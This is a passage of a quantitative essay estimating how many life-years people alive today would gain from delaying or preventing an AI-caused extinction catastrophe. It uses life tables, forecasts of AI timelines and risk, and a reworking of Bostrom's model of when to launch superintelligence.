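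The table below shows the gain from a ten-year delay for different strike dates. It uses the survivor curve at current death rates, and the percentages come from unrounded figures.

| Years until the catastrophe, s | Gain from a ten-year delay, G(s,10) (billions of life-years) | Gain from prevention, V(s) (billions of life-years) | Delay gain as share of prevention gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 365 | 22% |
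| 10 | 72 | 285 | 25% |
| 20 | 63 | 213 | 29% |
| 30 | 52 | 150 | 35% |
| 40 | 41 | 98 | 41% |
| 50 | 29 | 58 | 50% |

If the catastrophe is due now, the second decade of a twenty-year delay adds the same 72 billion life-years shown in the second row.

The gains fall as the catastrophe's date gets later because people alive today have fewer life-years left to lose, not because a later catastrophe is worse. If the catastrophe is due in forty years, they will already have lived 267 billion of their 365 billion life-years, which leaves 98 billion at stake.

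A high percentage can also be a small gain. Half of 58 billion life-years is much less than 22% of 365 billion. If the catastrophe would otherwise strike in eighty years, a ten-year delay would gain about 90% as many life-years as prevention, but prevention would gain only about 2.5 billion.

### Fewer survivors, and older ones

The later the catastrophe would strike, the less people alive today gain from preventing it or delaying it by ten years, because fewer of them would still be alive to benefit. The gain from prevention also shrinks because the survivors would be older and have fewer years left. Their age has little effect on the gain from a ten-year delay, because most of them would live through most of those years.

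| Years until the catastrophe | Present population still alive (billions) | Their average age | Average gain from a ten-year delay (years) | Average gain from prevention (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 34 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 42 | 9.5 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 48 | 9.3 | 31.6 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 55 | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 61 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 67 | 8.3 | 16.6 |

Over the fifty years, the number of survivors falls by 58%. The average gain per survivor from the delay falls by only 14%, from 9.6 years to 8.3, while the average gain from prevention falls by 62%. Dividing the fourth column by the fifth gives the percentages in the first table.

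The average age of the survivors rises by only 33 years over the fifty years because the oldest people die first. This slows the fall in average years left but doesn't stop it. Nobody alive today will be under 50 in 2076.

The later the catastrophe, the more of the gain goes to people who are young now. People now under 20 receive 33% of the life-years gained from a ten-year delay if the catastrophe is due now, 41% if it is due in twenty years and 57% if it is due in forty. The share going to people now aged 60 and over falls from 13% to 3% and then to almost nothing.

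### Someone aged 30 and someone aged 70

If a catastrophe that would strike in twenty years is postponed by ten years, a person who is 30 now gains 9.2 years on average and a person who is 70 now gains 1.1, according to GeoRank's world life table.

The 30-year-old has a 95% chance of being alive at 50, when the catastrophe was due. People who reach 50 live an average of 9.7 of the next ten years, so the expected gain is 95% of 9.7, or 9.2 years.

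A 70-year-old has a 26% chance of reaching 90. People who reach 90 live through an average of 4.3 years of the ten-year delay, so the expected gain is about 1.1 years. The chance of dying before the strike date reduces the gain by a factor of almost four, and the chance of dying during the delay reduces it by a factor of a little over two. A 70-year-old woman gains 1.4 years on average and a 70-year-old man gains 0.8, because more women reach 90.

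If the catastrophe were due now rather than in twenty years, the 30-year-old would gain 9.9 years and the 70-year-old 8.6. The later date reduces the younger person's gain by less than a year but removes nearly all of the older person's, because the 70-year-old can already live out most or all of a normal life before the catastrophe.

As a share of the gain from prevention, however, the delay is worth more to the 70-year-old. Preventing a catastrophe that would strike in twenty years would give the 30-year-old an average of 28.5 years, and the delay gives about a third of that. Prevention would give the 70-year-old only 1.2 years, and the delay gives about 95% of that.

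### A model without ageing

Bostrom's constant-hazard model can reproduce the fall in both gains but not the rise in the percentage. Because nobody in it ages, everyone still alive at the strike date has an average of 40 years left, whatever the date. The two gains, in billions of life-years, are:

V(s) = 8.3 × 40 × exp(−s/40)

G(s,d) = V(s) × (1 − exp(−d/40))

Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − exp(−d/40), which doesn't depend on s. For a ten-year delay, this ratio is 22% at every strike date.

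For a catastrophe due now, the life tables also give 22%. The agreement is a coincidence, since the model underestimates both gains by about 8 or 9%. For later dates the two methods diverge:

| Years until the catastrophe | Ten-year delay, constant hazard | Ten-year delay, life tables | Prevention, constant hazard | Prevention, life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 80 | 332 | 365 |
| 20 | 45 | 63 | 201 | 213 |
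| 50 | 21 | 29 | 95 | 58 |

(All figures in billions of life-years.)

If the catastrophe would strike in twenty years, the model is nearly right about the gain from prevention but underestimates the gain from the delay by 29%, because too many people in the model have died by then. If it would strike in fifty years, the model still underestimates the gain from the delay, and it overestimates the gain from prevention by about two-thirds, because people in their seventies and eighties in the model have another 40 years to live.

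Giving people different constant risks of death wouldn't solve the problem. Those at highest risk would tend to die first, so the survivors would have more years left on average than the original population. For later catastrophe dates, a ten-year delay would therefore give people a smaller share of the life-years they would gain from prevention. In the life tables that share rises, which requires each person's risk of death to grow with age.

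The constant-hazard model is therefore a poor choice for comparing a temporary delay with a permanent solution when the danger is decades away.

### How long a delay is worth half of prevention?

The later the catastrophe would strike, the shorter the delay needed to gain half as many life-years as prevention would. That delay is about 25 years for a catastrophe due now, 21 for one due in ten years, 18 for one in twenty, 15 for one in thirty, 13 for one in forty and 10 for one in fifty.

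In each case, the delay worth half of prevention is between 56% and 60% of the average years that survivors have left at the strike date. It would be 50% if they all had the same number of years left, but some live much longer than average, and the delay has to be longer to reach their later years. The constant-hazard model exaggerates this effect because it gives some people extremely long lives. In that model, the delay worth half of prevention is about 28 years whatever the strike date.

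These figures can help someone decide how much to prioritize a permanent solution. Suppose a treaty would last 15 years and the catastrophe would strike as soon as it collapsed. If the treaty began now, and the catastrophe would otherwise have struck immediately, people alive today would gain about a third as many life-years from the treaty as from prevention. If the treaty began in thirty years, and the catastrophe would otherwise have struck then, they would gain about half as many. People born in the meantime are not counted here, and for them the treaty would be a much poorer substitute for prevention.

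### If death rates keep falling

All these figures use current death rates. Official projections of the number of old people show how much falling death rates would matter. Everyone who will be 65 or over in 2060 is already at least 30, so their number doesn't depend on future births.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *An Aging World* includes projections to 2060. The bureau expects 2 billion people aged 65 and over in that year, up from 852 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Historic first* (2026). At current death rates, there would be about 1.6 billion. For the late 2070s, the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects 2.2 billion people aged 65 and over, compared with about 1.8 billion at current death rates. Both projections are between a fifth and a quarter higher than the totals at current death rates.

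The UN projections can't give the whole prevention gain, because they stop at the end of 2100, when about a tenth of the present population would still be alive even at current death rates. The projections for later years are also very uncertain. The methodology report for the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* explains that the main projection is an average of several thousand possible paths, and encourages readers to look at the range around it too.

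A simple way to continue the trend is to let death rates at every age fall by 0.85% a year. This raises the total for people alive today from 365 billion to 395 billion life-years. It also leaves about 2.2 billion people aged 65 and over in 2079, in line with the UN. It gives about 1.8 billion in 2060, which is below the Census Bureau's figure, so the assumption isn't especially optimistic. The results are approximate:

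| Years until the catastrophe | Gain from a ten-year delay (billions of life-years) | Gain from prevention (billions of life-years) | Delay gain as share of prevention gain | Delay worth half of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 395 | 20% | 27 years |
| 10 | 72 | 315 | 23% | 24 years |
| 20 | 64 | 243 | 26% | 21 years |
| 30 | 55 | 179 | 31% | 18 years |
| 40 | 45 | 124 | 36% | 15 years |
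| 50 | 34 | 79 | 43% | 12 years |

For a catastrophe due within twenty years, falling death rates raise the gain from a ten-year delay by less than 3%. The effect is larger for later dates because death rates have had longer to fall and the survivors are at ages when many people die. For a catastrophe fifty years away, falling death rates raise the gain from delay by about a sixth and the gain from prevention by more than a third.

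Prevention benefits more than the delay does, so at every catastrophe date the delay gains a smaller share of the life-years that prevention would gain. That share still rises as the catastrophe moves further away, from 20% to 43%, compared with 22% to 50% at current death rates.

To keep the share constant, medicine would have to cancel the effect of ageing on the risk of death. In the formula fitted to the world life table, the main part of that risk grows by about 10% with each year of age, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 9% a year for people's risk to stay the same as they grew older. This is roughly ten times as fast as in the scenario above, though some people hope advanced AI could bring medical progress on that scale.

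### Estimates that ignore the date

Some estimates of what is at stake for people alive today do not depend on when the catastrophe would happen. One example is the Effective Altruism Forum post *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*. It assumes that delaying AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) by one day is worth 10 billion life-days if AGI would otherwise cause extinction, and multiplies this by a 10% chance that it would.

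Ten billion is about 20% too high for a catastrophe that would strike now, since 8.3 billion people are alive. It is nearly 50% too high for one that would strike in twenty years, and more than twice the right figure for one in forty. These errors are small enough for a rough order of magnitude, which is how the post presents its answer, but they would matter in a comparison between delays at different dates.

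The error is larger in estimates of the value of preventing extinction over a whole century. A post on the same forum multiplied the risk of extinction this century by a population of 8 billion. A commenter pointed out that this overstates the loss to people alive today, because over the century people not yet born gradually replace them, and those who remain have fewer years left to lose as they age.

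The first reason is that fewer of the people alive today would still be living when a later catastrophe struck. According to Visic, in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, the UN expects a world population of 10.19 billion in 2070. At current death rates, only about 4.2 billion of them would be people who are alive today. A catastrophe that year would kill over 10 billion people, but this count excludes about six in ten of them because they have not been born yet.

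The second reason matters only if we count life-years rather than deaths. A catastrophe in fifty years would kill 42% as many of the people alive today as one now would, but take only 16% as many life-years from them. Using today's totals for a catastrophe at that date would overstate deaths by a factor of 2.4 and life-years lost by a factor of more than six. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, the overall error is smaller, because the early years account for more of the expected loss.

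The post argued that making extinction risk a top priority may depend on caring about future people. As the commenter noted, the correction strengthens that argument because it lowers the estimated benefit to people alive now.

Lewis had made a similar point in 2018. He compared spending a billion dollars to reduce the risk of extinction in 2018 with spending the same amount in 2028 to reduce that year's risk equally. The later spending is worth less to someone who counts only people alive in 2018, because some of them will have died by 2028.

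On current figures, waiting ten years reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe by 22%. Deaths reduce the number of people by 8%, and the survivors' average remaining years fall by 15%.

Lewis concludes that counting only present people implies a fairly short time horizon and makes near-term risks especially important. He also thinks the yearly risk of extinction may be lower now than it will be later. More of the danger would then come when people alive today have fewer years left to live, so work to reduce the risk over the whole century would benefit them less.

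## What if neither the date nor the catastrophe is certain?

If a catastrophe due in five years has a 20% chance of happening, postponing it by another five years gains people alive today about 8 billion life-years on average. If the extra time also reduces the chance to 18%, they gain about 6 billion more. For a short delay, the gain depends much more on the probability of the catastrophe than on its date. Moving the date from 2030 to 2050 lowers the gain from a one-year delay by about a fifth, while estimates of the probability range from 1% to 18% and higher, and the gain rises in proportion to the probability.

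### Adding a probability

Let p be the probability that the catastrophe happens. A delay gains no life-years if the catastrophe was never going to happen, so a delay that doesn't change p gains p × G(s,d) life-years on average. For example, a five-year postponement of a catastrophe due in five years gains 39 billion life-years if the catastrophe is certain. If p is 20%, the expected gain is 7.8 billion.

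Suppose the delay also gives researchers time to make AI safer, and reduces the probability from p to p′. Without the delay, people alive today can expect to lose p × V(s) life-years. With the delay, they can expect to lose p′ × V(s+d). The gain is the difference:

gain = p·V(s) − p′·V(s+d)

V(s) is the same as G(s,d) + V(s+d), so we can rewrite this as:

gain = p·G(s,d) + (p − p′)·V(s+d)

To see why, imagine a hundred equally likely futures. Without the delay, the catastrophe happens after five years in 20 of them. With the delay, it happens after ten years in 18 of those 20 and never happens in the other two. People in all 20 gain the years they live between the old date and the new one, which is the p·G(s,d) term. People in the two futures where the delay prevents the catastrophe also gain the years they live after the new date, which is V(10), or 285 billion life-years. Two per cent of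 285 billion is 5.7 billion, and adding the 7.8 billion from the first term gives a total expected gain of 13.5 billion.

The risk would have to fall by 2.7 percentage points during the delay, to 17.3%, for the lower risk to add as many life-years as the extra time does. A project that made AI safer without moving the date would need to cut the risk by only 2.4 points to match the delay alone, because preventing the catastrophe would also save the life-years between years five and ten.

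A cut of 2.7 points is 14% of the original risk. This percentage is the same whatever p is, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree on it. The percentage does depend on the dates. To match a ten-year delay, the risk must fall by 28% of its original level if the catastrophe is due now, 42% if it is due in twenty years and about 70% if it is due in forty. When the danger is close, even modest progress on safety can be worth more to people alive today than the delay.

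A delay could also raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up. In the example, the extra five years would be worth having unless the delay raised the risk from 20% to more than 22.7%.

### When the date is uncertain

With several possible dates, we calculate the gain for each one and weight it by its probability:

gain from delay = Σ p(s)·G(s,d)

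Here p(s) is the probability that the catastrophe strikes in year s, and these probabilities add up to p.

Suppose a catastrophe is certain but equally likely to come in ten years or in forty. A ten-year delay gains 72 billion life-years if the catastrophe was due in ten years and 41 billion if it was due in forty, an average of about 56 billion. Using the midpoint, 25 years, gives 58 billion, which is close. Preventing the catastrophe gains an average of about 192 billion life-years, but using the midpoint gives 181 billion. That estimate is too low because people alive today lose more life-years if the catastrophe comes 15 years before the midpoint than they gain if it comes 15 years after.

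The date of a catastrophe and its probability may be linked. If AI that arrives early is also more dangerous, because people have had less time to prepare, early dates deserve more weight than a forecast of AI progress alone would give them.

### Three measures that people call a delay

People use "delay" for measures that do quite different things to the risk. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next twenty years, if it has not happened already, and no chance after that, because by then researchers will have learned to control AI. The total risk is 18.2%. Here are three possible policies:

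- **Moving every date back.** Governments halt all AI development for five years, including the experiments that safety researchers need. Nothing happens during the halt, and then the same twenty dangerous years begin.
- **Removing the risk for a time.** Governments halt the dangerous work for five years, but safety research continues at full speed and finishes on its original date. Only fifteen dangerous years are left.
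- **Lowering the yearly risk.** Nobody halts anything, but stricter testing reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75% in each of the twenty years.

| Policy | Total risk | Gain (billions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.2% | – |
| Every date moves back five years | 18.2% | 6.7 |
| Yearly risk falls by a quarter for twenty years | 14.0% | 12.3 |
| No risk for the first five years | 14.0% | 15.0 |

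Of the two five-year halts, the one during which safety research continues gains more than twice as many life-years, because it prevents some catastrophes altogether, while the halt without research only postpones them.

Stricter testing leaves the same total risk as five risk-free years but saves fewer life-years, because it reduces the risk gradually. The risk-free years come at the start, when people alive today would lose the most life-years in a catastrophe.

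If the yearly risk stayed at 1% forever, the two halts would have the same effect, because any five dangerous years would carry the same risk as any other five. The distinction matters only if the danger changes over time, as most people who want a pause hope it will.

### Forecasts as strike dates

No forecaster publishes a date for an extinction-level AI catastrophe in a form we can use directly. Many forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, but a very capable AI might never kill anyone, or might do so years after it arrives. The dates below are therefore rough stand-ins for s.

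The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group estimated that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in its scenario, and that progress at 75% of the scenario's speed would bring the milestone in mid-2027. Another of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, was more cautious, giving the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

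On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the latest median date for the first "general AI system" is November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. In the few months since June 2026, the median for a "weakly general" system has moved from June 2028 to September 2027. Forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after the weaker system, though the middle half of that forecast runs from eight months to almost ten years.

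The specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a longer wait. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The panel's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

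AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, reports that researchers see an even chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 as the equivalent date for automating every occupation. The two events sound almost the same, and nobody knows quite why the answers are 56 years apart.

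The next table treats some of these dates as if a catastrophe were certain to strike then.

| Strike date | Forecast it comes from | Gain from a one-year delay (billions of life-years) | Gain from prevention (billions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Metaculus, first general AI | 8.0 | 332 |
| 2042 | AI researchers, every task | 7.1 | 240 |
| 2050 | Expert panel, AGI | 6.3 | 187 |
| 2098 | AI researchers, every occupation | 1.0 | 8 |

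Delaying the catastrophe by one year is worth 21% less if it would otherwise strike in 2050 rather than 2030, and preventing it is worth 44% less. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe should therefore roughly agree on the value of a short delay, even if they disagree about whether AGI is four or 24 years away. The delay is nearly worthless to people alive today only for the 2098 date, because few of them would still be living by then.

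The strike date in our formula is the date of the catastrophe if nothing were done to delay it, and not every forecast is made on that basis. The AI Futures Project now assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any government slowdown. The expert panel's dates don't depend on that assumption. The panel also gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If its members have already allowed for a slowdown in their AGI dates, adding a delay to those dates would count part of it twice.

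The panel has also forecast catastrophes directly, which gives a better idea of when one might happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A tenth of the century's risk therefore comes before the end of 2030, four-tenths between then and 2050, and half after that.

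Suppose a catastrophe that kills everyone follows this timing, with the risk spread evenly within each period. If the catastrophe is going to happen, delaying it by a year gains an average of 5.5 billion life-years. Delaying one set for 2050, the median date, would gain 6.3 billion. The average is lower because half the risk comes after 2050, when the number of survivors from today's population falls from over six billion to almost none.

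### How likely is the catastrophe?

The largest recent source for p is AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In answers collected in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

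These numbers are probably too high to use as p, even for someone who trusts the researchers completely. The question includes futures in which people lose control of the world but go on living, while p should cover only those in which they die. It also sets no deadline, so some of the risk may fall after everyone alive today is dead.

The sample also has problems. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients answered. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew names from.

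Other estimates are lower, or apply to a different event. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. Only 168 people contributed to that forecast, and their incentives are skewed because they couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The expert panel's 10% by 2100 is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the chance of one that kills everyone should be lower. If AI progress is slow, the panel's figure is only 2%.

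Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recently put the chance of extinction through AI within ten years at more than 10%. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that such claims can't be proved or disproved, as scientific claims must be. She has a point about the precision of the numbers, because there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so every figure here is an opinion. But a decision about delay still depends on some view of the risk, and refusing to give a number usually amounts to treating the risk as zero.

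The table below shows what a one-year delay is worth at different probabilities if it does nothing to reduce the risk.

| Probability of catastrophe | 2030 strike (millions of life-years) | 2050 strike (millions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 63 |
| 10% | 800 | 630 |
| 18.3% | 1,470 | 1,150 |

Someone who can't choose between these probabilities can average them, because the value of a pure delay is proportional to p. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should value the delay as if the risk were 10%. For the same reason, if we give every survey respondent's opinion equal weight, the mean estimate is more useful here than the median.

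The value of preventing a catastrophe depends as much on its timing as on its probability. A 10% risk puts about 32 billion life-years at stake for people alive today if it is spread evenly over the next ten years, but about 17 billion if it follows the expert panel's timing up to 2100.

### The price of one day

The Effective Altruism Forum post on delaying AGI by one day also valued its expected gain of a billion life-days at $0.50 per life-day, or about $0.5 billion in total.

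The price of $0.50 per day of life comes from GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply. By the post's figures, an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or $10,000 per life. For that to work out to $0.50 a day, each person saved would have to live another 20,000 days, or about 55 years, which is plausible if most of them are young children.

With today's population of 8.3 billion and a 10% risk of a catastrophe now, a day's delay gains an expected 830 million life-days, worth about $415 million. If the catastrophe would instead strike in 2050, about 6.35 billion of today's people would still be alive, and the delay would be worth about $320 million. Changing the probability has a much bigger effect than changing the date. For a catastrophe due now, a day's delay is worth $42 million at a 1% risk and $760 million at 18.3%.

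A reply to the post restated the calculation but confused days with years. It gave $0.50 as the price of an extra year of life instead of an extra day, and described the delay as lasting a year. It also put a tenth of the population at about ten million instead of 830 million. At $0.50 per year of life, a day's delay would be worth only a little over $1 million, but the reply repeated the original $500 million, so the errors did not affect its conclusion.

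The reply's better point is that $0.50 is the price at which good charities can currently add a day to someone's life, not the value of that day to the person who lives it. People in rich countries often spend thousands of dollars on medical care to gain a day. The $415 million is therefore the most a donor should pay for a day's delay if the money would otherwise go to those charities. It is also doubtful, according to the reply, that anyone could buy a delay this way, because no existing project is ready to use $500 million to bring one about.

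### The cost of reducing the risk

Lewis asked how much it costs to save a life-year by making extinction less likely. He considered all causes of extinction, not only AI, and assumed a 1% risk over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year. He supposed that a billion dollars spent in one year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, an absolute reduction of one in a million.

One-millionth of his 247 billion life-years is 247,000, which would make the cost about $4,000 per life-year. He used ranges instead of single values in his model and got an expected gain of about 330,000 life-years. That implies a cost of about $3,000 per life-year, but he reports a mean of $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

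The two figures probably differ because the higher one averages the cost per life-year over many runs of a model, while the $3,000 is the cost divided by the average number of life-years gained. In a few runs of such a model, the money achieves almost nothing, so the cost per life-year is enormous and pulls the average up. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible should use the $3,000 figure.

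We use $9,200 because it is his headline figure. He makes clear that it applies to a single year's spending, in 2018. If we replace his 247 billion life-years with our 365 billion, the cost falls to about $6,200.

The average cost rises from $6,200 to about $22,000 per life-year, near the top of Lewis's range, if someone spends a billion dollars every year for a century and each year's money reduces only that year's risk. Later spending would protect fewer life-years, because people alive today would have only 58 billion left in 2076 and almost none in the 2120s. Over the hundred years, an average of about 102 billion life-years would be at stake, or 28% of the number at stake today.

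The assumed risk affects the average cost even more than the timing does. If the risk over the century were 10% instead of 1%, and a billion dollars still removed a hundredth of each year's share of that risk, the average cost would fall from $22,000 to $2,200.

A comment on the Lewis post used much more optimistic assumptions. It put the risk that AI kills everyone within fifty years at 10% and assumed that a billion dollars would reduce that risk to 9.9%. With eight billion lives at risk, the cost is $125 per life saved. Spreading the risk evenly over the fifty years and counting only people alive today raises this to about $160, or about $5 per life-year, because on average only 6.1 billion of them would still be living when the catastrophe came.

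In the comment, a billion dollars reduces the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, compared with one in a million in Lewis's model. The reduction is larger because the comment assumes a yearly risk twenty times higher and has the money reduce fifty years of risk instead of one. Neither estimate of the reduction is based on a measurement of what safety research achieves. Another commenter had built a model that gave a cost of about £2 per healthy year of life, but on reflection thought the true figure should be at least ten or a hundred times higher.

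## What if advanced AI would also lengthen lives?

If advanced AI could end ageing, people alive today who died during a delay would miss the longer life. Suppose that launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that the risk falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is about eight months. When we replace his death rates with the actual death rates of people alive today, the best wait becomes nearly nine years.

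### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

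If the risk is x, launching now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Using our estimate of 44 years left instead of 40 barely changes this limit, which is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than either. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he told a commenter that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

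A smaller benefit gives a much lower limit. If a successful launch raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing could not be cured, launching now would beat never launching only if the risk were below 33%. If those years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

The limit also depends on age, because younger people have more years to lose. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 70%. The limit would be 34% for a 40-year-old and 23% for a ten-year-old.

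Unequal access would lower the limit too. One commenter asked why we should expect everyone to receive the treatment. We calculate that the limit would be about three-quarters if only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest lived ordinary lifespans, and about a quarter if only one person in a hundred got them.

### What people gain and lose by waiting

Someone who prefers launching now to never launching might still prefer to launch in ten years, when the risk may be lower. Bostrom's second model deals with this choice. It uses five quantities:

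- t is the number of years until launch.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed at which safety research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

The average number of years people have left, if the launch comes after t years, is:

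E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the years people live before the launch. If the launch is certain to kill everyone whenever it happens, the second term is zero and delay adds only these years. Multiplying them by 8.3 billion people gives the constant-hazard model's estimate of the gain from delaying a catastrophe that would otherwise happen now.

The second term is the years people can expect after the launch. It multiplies the chance that a person is still alive at the launch, e^(−m0·t), by the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − p0·e^(−r·t), and by the 1,400 years that person can then expect to live, 1/m1.

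Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the launch comes after ten years. People live an average of 8.8 years before the launch, and 78% are still alive when it comes. By then the risk is 7%. The second term is therefore 0.78 × 0.93 × 1,400, or about 1,014 years, which makes the total about 1,023. Launching today would give 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. The ten-year wait removes about two-thirds of the risk but still lowers life expectancy, because 22% of people die in the meantime.

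### The best launch date

To find the best date, we differentiate E(t) and set the result to zero:

e^(−m0·t) · [1 − m0/m1 + p0·(m0 + r)·e^(−r·t)/m1] = 0

The factor outside the brackets is never zero, so the expression inside them must be. Multiplying it by m1 and rearranging gives:

p0·e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The left side is the risk at time t. The right side doesn't contain t or p0, so people should wait until the risk has fallen to a fixed level and then launch. Solving for t gives Bostrom's formula for the best launch date:

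t* = (1/r) · ln( p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1) )

If the risk is already at or below the fixed level, launching now is best. With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the level is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% would reach that level after eight months.

To see where the level comes from, call the current risk P and write the same condition another way:

r·P = m0·(1 − P) − m1

The left side is how much another year of waiting reduces the risk. The right side is the share of people who would die during that year and miss a launch that would have gone well, minus a small amount for the year of ordinary life that everyone else lives. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

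The best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If the risk starts at 80%, the best wait is about 14 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, but less than two years when it falls by 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. With no progress, waiting achieves nothing in this model, so it is best to launch at once.

A commenter recalculated Bostrom's table of waiting times and found a mistake. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

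### The death rate is too high

Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the 0.75% implied by the daily deaths he cites, so waiting for advanced AI looks much deadlier in the model than it is today.

At a constant death rate of 0.75% a year, the best wait in the example is about 11 years instead of eight months. But that rate is too low for later years, because the people alive today will age.

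We can avoid both errors by using the survivor curve. The condition for the best launch date still holds if m0 changes over time, so we replace m0 with the death rate that the present population would have at each date. We estimate this rate at about 0.7% now, 1% in ten years and 1.4% in twenty. The best wait is then nearly nine years, and the risk at launch is about 8%.

The table shows the best wait for different starting risks, each falling by 10% a year. The first column of results is Bostrom's, and we calculated the other two.

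| Risk if launched today | Bostrom's rate, 2.5% | Constant 0.75% | Survivor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years | 19 years |

Bostrom's advice to launch immediately when the risk is low still holds after the correction, but the risk must be much lower than he calculated. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is best when it starts below about 6%, compared with 18.6% in his version.

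A badly timed launch also loses people more years of life than his model implies. In his model, waiting eight months adds less than one year to the 1,120 that people could expect from launching today. With the survivor curve, waiting nearly nine years adds about 80 years.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper question many of its assumptions but not this death rate. One calculated how long people would wait to launch if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% example, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008. With the survivor curve, an 11-year wait gives people alive today about 1,200 years, so they lose nothing compared with launching now.

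Another commenter worried that people who repeated the calculation each year would always find a reason to wait. They would eventually launch if the risk really falls, because each year brings it closer to the level at which launching is best. If each new calculation counted everyone then alive, including people born since the first, the population would stay younger and its death rate would stay closer to today's, so the wait would be closer to 11 years than nine.

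Under the survivor curve, a delay can benefit people alive today even if it does nothing for safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from launching advanced AI is 95% and never falls. Under Bostrom's formula, launching now is best, but we find that people alive today would do best to wait about 21 years. Most of them are young, so they can live those years with little risk of dying, then face the AI risk when they have fewer years left to lose. In the constant-hazard model, remaining life expectancy doesn't fall with age, so there is no reason to wait.

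The best wait is longer again if success brings a smaller benefit. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the 20% example would be about 11 years under Bostrom's formula. Using the survivor curve and assuming success adds 20 years to each survivor's life, we get about 16 years.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly once researchers can study the system they are about to launch, and then to bring diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

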